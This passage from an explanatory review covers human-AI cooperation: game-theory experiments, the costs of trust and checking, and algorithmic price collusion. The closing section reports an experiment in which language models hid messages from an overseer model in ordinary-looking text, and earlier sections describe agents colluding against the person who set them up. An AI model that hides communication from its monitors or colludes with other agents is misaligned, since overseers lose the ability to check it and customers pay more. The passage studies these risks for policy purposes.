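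Everyone knew the rule, so these results can't show how much knowing it changed people's behaviour. They show that even a rule as short as Grim can confuse people. How many points a confused partner loses depends on the rule. At δ = 0.9, a partner who always cooperates earns 30 points against either Grim or TFT. One who defects only in the first round earns 29.3 against TFT but just 5 against Grim. A designer who expects human partners should choose a rule under which they lose few points for a mistake.

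Other recent experiments gave people less information about the agent's strategy. *When Trust Collides* (2025) described one opponent as an AI that followed human-coded rules. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* showed players what share of the bots cooperated. Players could not work out from either description how a particular agent would respond to a defection.

People can also respond to a rule they have only seen in action. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, the odds that participants cooperated were 2.53 times as high with a TFT partner as with one that moved at random. Someone who would cooperate half the time with the random partner would therefore cooperate about 72 percent of the time with TFT. The gap grew during the game. But a partner that always cooperated raised the odds almost as much, by a factor of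 2.34, so people may have been responding to friendly behaviour without noticing that it was conditional.

### Messages about what the agent will do next

A message about an agent's next moves may be more useful to a person than the agent's code. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) started with S++, a learning algorithm that switches between simpler strategies depending on how well each has scored. S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but in four repeated games with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds.

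Crandall and colleagues then built S#, which can also exchange messages from a fixed list with its partner. It describes the plan it is following and considers its partner's proposals when choosing a new one. Three studies of S# involved 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

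Neither side had to keep its promises. S# usually did, because its messages came from the plan it was about to carry out, but many people broke some of theirs. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people could have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# agents if they had kept their promises and stayed cooperative once cooperation was established.

Messages can also help when no single move counts as cooperation. In a game about sharing a set of blocks, where each round takes several moves, S# uses general phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and leaves its partner to infer the details. An early version of S# that could send messages but not respond to them still earned much more with people than S++ did. This is encouraging for games like Coins, where explaining the rule fully would mean including the networks.

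*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment with 234 people in which chatting with the language model GPT-5.2 before the first round raised cooperation from 49 to 84 percent. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With the same opportunities to chat, people tended to reciprocate with human partners but to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. This did them little harm because the AI rarely defected first, but the chat may only have reassured them, without teaching them how the AI would react to a defection.

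### Telling people that their partner is a machine

An owner who publishes an agent's rule also reveals that the agent is a machine, which may put some people off. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, recruited 698 people online for a Prisoner's Dilemma of at least 50 rounds. Half played with another person and half with S++, without messages. Within each group, about half were told the truth about whether their partner was human, and the rest were told the opposite.

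People cooperated 46 percent of the time with S++ and 41 percent with other people. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled out the advantage of S++ when people knew it was a bot. The belief made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people were less willing to cooperate with a supposed bot even after it had made the same moves as a supposed human.

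The researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice didn't help. The researchers did not explain how the bot would respond to cooperation or defection, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining the rule would have reduced the penalty.

Later studies differ on whether people cooperate less with AI than with humans. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* used one-round games and found that 600 participants in Japan cooperated equally with both, while 604 in the United States cooperated less with AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people made choices that reduced payoffs when dealing with AI in all five games. But *Playing Against the Machine* found that people cooperated no less with AI once they could chat with their partner,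 and *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that a group's behaviour predicted cooperation, while labelling a partner as AI or human did not.

The agent's behavior may explain some of these differences. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people knew they were dealing with machines and exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, but less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated.

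### When checking is worth its price

Partners also have to check whether the agent has cooperated, which can take time and effort. For example, a customer may need to check a bill or compare a recommended product with others. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, model trust as a way to check less often.

In their main example, players get 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. A player also loses 0.25 points each time it checks the other player's move. TFT has to check every round. The trusting strategy plays TFT until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. It then keeps cooperating and checks only one round in four, at random. If it catches a defection, it returns to TFT.

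Over 50 rounds with a reliable partner, checks reduce TFT's score by 12.5 points and the trusting strategy's by about 3.7. But the trusting strategy is more vulnerable to a disguised defector, which cooperates for three rounds to gain trust and then defects. Such a defector exploits the trusting strategy four times on average before a check catches it, compared with once for TFT.

How often a partner should check depends on this risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent is a disguised defector. If the partner checks with probability p in each of the 47 rounds after trust begins, its expected cost is roughly

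(0.25 × 47 × p) + 0.1/p.

The first part is the loss from checking and the second is the loss to a defector. The total is lowest when p is about 0.09, or one check every 11 rounds. If the stakes are ten times as high but the loss per check is the same, the partner should check once every three or four rounds.

Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy successful strategies. The trusting strategy was the most common when each check deducted up to about 0.3 points from a player's score. When the deduction was much larger, constant defection took over. Disguised defectors did best in games that averaged 20 rounds and had stakes 1,000 times as high, because the gain from one betrayal was too large for later cooperation to match. In longer games, the trusting strategy could persist despite high stakes. But when the deduction was small and trusting players rarely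 checked, the option to trust led to less cooperation than TFT produced without that option.

The model assumes that a check always reveals the truth and that a disguised defector knows exactly when its partner will start to trust it. Han and colleagues call the second assumption the worst case for trust, and suggest that trusting players avoid revealing when they will start to trust. A partner may therefore want to read the agent's rule but keep its own checking rule private.

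A partner can also use the model to decide how many points to give up for proof of an agent's rule before the game. In the 50-round example, proof that the agent will reciprocate would save a TFT player 12.5 points in checks. It would save a trusting player 3.7 points in checks, plus about 0.4 points in expected losses if there is a 10 percent chance of facing a disguised defector. At ten times the stakes, that expected loss rises to 4 points, so the proof would be worth about 7.7 points to a partner who still checks one round in four.

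## Whether openness serves partners, overseers or colluding agents

Letting a partner read an agent's rule can benefit both agents but harm people outside the game. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a case where this openness mostly does good. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If each cleans its own streets, it gets 30,000 units. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000, because it also values the other's gift. But a fund gets 50,000 by cleaning its streets while the other gives to global warming, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If donors insist that the funds' AI systems be open source, each system can read the other's code and give to global warming only if the other will.

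Two shops that would both earn more by keeping prices high can use open code to cooperate in the same way as the funds, but at their customers' expense. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that we generally want firms to compete on price, and that much of the research on getting AI systems to cooperate could also help people who want to prevent that cooperation. A regulator would want to read the code of both the funds and the shops, but would want only the funds, not the shops, to be able to read each other's code.

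### What researchers want agents to show

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, want agents to carry identifiers so that reputations can form. They also want monitoring that protects privacy but can still catch an owner who claims to run one agent but actually runs another. They see promise in agents that read or simulate each other, though they say this has no practical uses yet.

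Hammond and colleagues are more cautious about binding commitments, because the same tools make threats credible. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. They want limits on which commitments agents can make, and they want people to be able to intervene when the stakes are high. This puts partners and overseers in conflict, since some commitments are credible only if nobody can intervene. The power to intervene may also be less useful than it seems. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane after its operators, who had a minute to override it, decided to trust it.

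The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes studying the traits that make agents cooperate or fail to. It groups them into five clusters: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, handling of social norms, and strategic ability. The post doesn't sort the traits by how an inspector could check them, but a written rule makes some much easier to check than others:

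| Property | In a short written rule | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruism** | Read the weight on other players' payoffs, if there is one | Offer it costly chances to help |
| **Punishing those who harm others** | Look for a line that does this | Stage an offence against a third party |
| **Exploitability** | Calculate a partner's best reply | Train opponents against it |
| **Keeping promises at a cost** | Read the rule and check that nobody can replace it | Make a promise costly to keep and see what it does |
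| **Persuasiveness** | Test its messages on people or other agents | Test its messages on people or other agents |

The first two are dispositions, which an inspector can read in a written rule but usually has to infer from a network's behavior. Persuasiveness depends on how others react, so an inspector can't determine it by reading either kind of agent's code. The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't claim that the properties on its list are desirable. An agent that punishes people for breaking a norm can help protect a fishery or enforce a cartel.

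### Why cooperation in a test game proves little

The post gives four reasons not to infer much from a language model's cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. These games are too simple to represent real situations, and in more complicated games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also react strongly to how a game is described, and the famous games probably appeared in their training data. A model that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it failed to notice that defecting would serve its goals better. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

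Tit-for-tat written in ordinary code avoids most of these problems. It responds to the same moves in the same way whatever the game is called, and it doesn't look for opportunities, so it can't miss one. But the first problem remains, because a test in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't show whether copying the other player's last move is sensible when buying from a supplier.

The Cooperative AI Foundation would instead test one property at a time across many different tasks and use simulated games to check whether the results predict how groups of agents behave. This seems a better use of such games, although the foundation acknowledges that missing or badly defined properties could undermine the work.

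### How much agents need to know about each other

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information agents need before they cooperate. They had eight short programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. One of the programs, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will. Instead of its partner's code, each program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. It added up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperated if the total reached a set level, called its caution.

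The researchers then varied how much the list revealed about the partner. They measured transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removed. If a program starts with eight equally likely partners, narrowing them to four equally likely ones gives a transparency of 1/3, and narrowing them to two gives 2/3. The programs that were hard to tell apart were those that behaved alike in one version of the experiment and those with similar code in the other.

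At each level of caution from 0.5 upwards, full cooperation became an equilibrium at some level of transparency and remained one at every higher level:

| Caution | Transparency needed, based on behaviour | Transparency needed, based on code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

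Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With a caution of 0.8 and information based on behaviour, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium above this threshold, but no simulated population settled on it. Below the threshold, populations defected except in three narrow ranges of transparency, where they cycled and cooperated about 20 percent of the time.

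The researchers treat this cooperation as collusion because they are considering agents that someone has set to check or compete with one another. If the agents cooperate, they benefit but defeat the purpose of the arrangement. The payoffs are the same as in any other Prisoner's Dilemma, but the loser is the person who set up the arrangement, who isn't one of the players. That person can use the table to set limits on how much information the agents get. The table also suggests that hiding the code isn't enough, because information about behaviour led to full cooperation too.

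The exact thresholds shouldn't guide policy, because they come from eight toy programs and some outcomes depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that question, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but cautious programs could also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency. The researchers expect a similar effect in leading language models but haven't tested it.

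### A punishment that nobody wrote

Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without reading each other's code. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. The result held when the firms had different costs and when the number of firms changed.

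High prices alone don't show that the algorithms had learned to reciprocate, just as cooperating with cooperative partners doesn't show that an agent would retaliate. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained algorithm to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its own price, and then both prices gradually recovered. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts for a limited time and then return to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote a similar response into amTFT by hand, whereas these algorithms learned it in training.

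Later researchers have used this forced price cut as a test. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) forces one agent to deviate after 350,000 steps and counts a price cut by the other agent within five steps as evidence of cooperation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) addresses the worry that averaging many simulations could create a pattern that no single simulation contains. It finds punishment in every simulation where the algorithms reached an equilibrium, though its severity varied.

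The test can still mislead an auditor. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a rival's price can fall and recover this way, and the original cut can lose money, even when the algorithms have no punishment scheme and aren't in equilibrium. For example, an algorithm might cut its price only because it rarely encountered that situation in training. The paper also cites simpler algorithms that reached high prices even though they couldn't punish rivals. A regulator who relied on the forced cut could therefore accuse sellers whose algorithms had learned no punishment, or clear sellers whose customers were overpaying.

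According to the work described in that paper, a systematic test would check every way in which one seller could deviate. Researchers have done this for algorithms with two possible prices, which allow 16 strategies if each algorithm responds only to both sellers' last prices. With 15 prices there are about 10²⁶⁴, too many to list. An auditor with a copy of one algorithm's table can find the rival's best reply without listing every strategy, because a standard calculation needs to cover only the 225 combinations of last prices. An auditor who sees only market prices can't do this calculation.

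An auditor can also use sales data alone to estimate a seller's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by consistently charging a different price, given its rivals' prices. Suppose a shop sells 100 items at $10 and would have sold 130 at $9. If each item costs the shop $4, it earned $600 but would have earned $650 at the lower price, which suggests that something other than competition is keeping its price up. If each item costs $7, it earned $300 and would have earned only $260 at the lower price. In experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), a regulator who knew very little about a seller's costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

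These problems matter outside simulations. Hammond and colleagues report a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations. This is strong evidence that customers paid more, but it doesn't show which response by the algorithms kept prices up.

### Auditing a written price-matching rule

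Suppose a shop publishes the rule "we match any lower price the same day". The shop and a rival both charge $10 for an item that costs them $6. Each day, 100 customers buy one item each from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop therefore makes a profit of 50 × $4 = $200 a day.

Without the rule, the rival could cut its price to $9, win every customer and earn $300 that day. With the rule, both shops would charge $9 and the rival would earn 50 × $3 = $150. The rival sees that a price cut wouldn't win it any customers, so it has no reason to make one, though customers may see the rule as a promise of low prices.

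An auditor can work this out from one line of text, without forcing a price cut or waiting for one. The auditor doesn't need to know the shops' costs, because a matched $1 cut loses the rival $50 a day whatever the items cost, as long as lower prices don't attract new customers. A regulator can also ask whoever wrote the rule why the shop adopted it. With a trained network, perhaps nobody at the firm intended to punish price cuts, and Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover collusion of that kind.

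But an auditor who reads only one rule can miss harm that comes from two rules interacting. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing bots on Amazon that responded to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Suppose one bot always charges 1 percent less than its rival and the other always charges 27 percent more. Each rule looks harmless, but every time both bots update, prices are multiplied by 0.99 × 1.27, a rise of about 26 percent. A $100 book would pass $24 million after 55 rounds. An auditor could predict this growth with one multiplication, but would need both rules to do it.

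### Who should be able to read the rule

Opening an agent to both partners and overseers makes most sense when their interests agree, as with the charitable funds. But a colluding partner can read whatever the regulator can. Two sellers with published rules could each confirm on the first day that the other would punish a price cut, whereas the algorithms in the 2025 pricing study had 350,000 steps to learn before the researchers tested them. An honest owner that opens its agent also lets partners look for weaknesses in it.

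An owner could instead show the rule only to overseers, for example by giving a regulator the code or running a confidential audit on secure hardware. Hiding the rule from partners hurts them most in a single high-stakes game, because in a long relationship they can respond to what the agent does. But sellers' algorithms can also respond to each other's behavior, so hiding their rules from each other won't prevent the kind of collusion that Calvano and colleagues found, where the algorithms learned from prices alone. The overseer must also be able to understand the rule and keep it secret.

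Even a regulator's verdict can reveal too much. If the regulator announces that an agent never defects first, partners learn something about its rule without seeing any code. That would help the charitable funds. For competing sellers, the regulator might do better to announce only that an agent has passed, without publishing the criteria.

If the rule is closed to everyone, the owner protects its trade secrets and makes it harder for rivals to plan around the rule. Partners have to rely on the agent's record or a deposit, and overseers have to rely on market data, which leaves them uncertain about costs and punishment. A regulator can still change the market itself. Hammond and colleagues cite work showing that allowing prices to move only in larger steps can obstruct collusion. But customers bear the cost of any problem until somebody detects it.

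Customers are worst off if sellers' agents can read each other and the regulator can't read any of them. Agents may be able to create this situation without their owners' help. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid messages to another model in ordinary-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 percent of the time, and the success rate rose when the models exchanging messages shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A regulator who keeps sellers' code confidential therefore also has to watch what their agents send each other, and may not be able to tell whether the text contains a hidden message.
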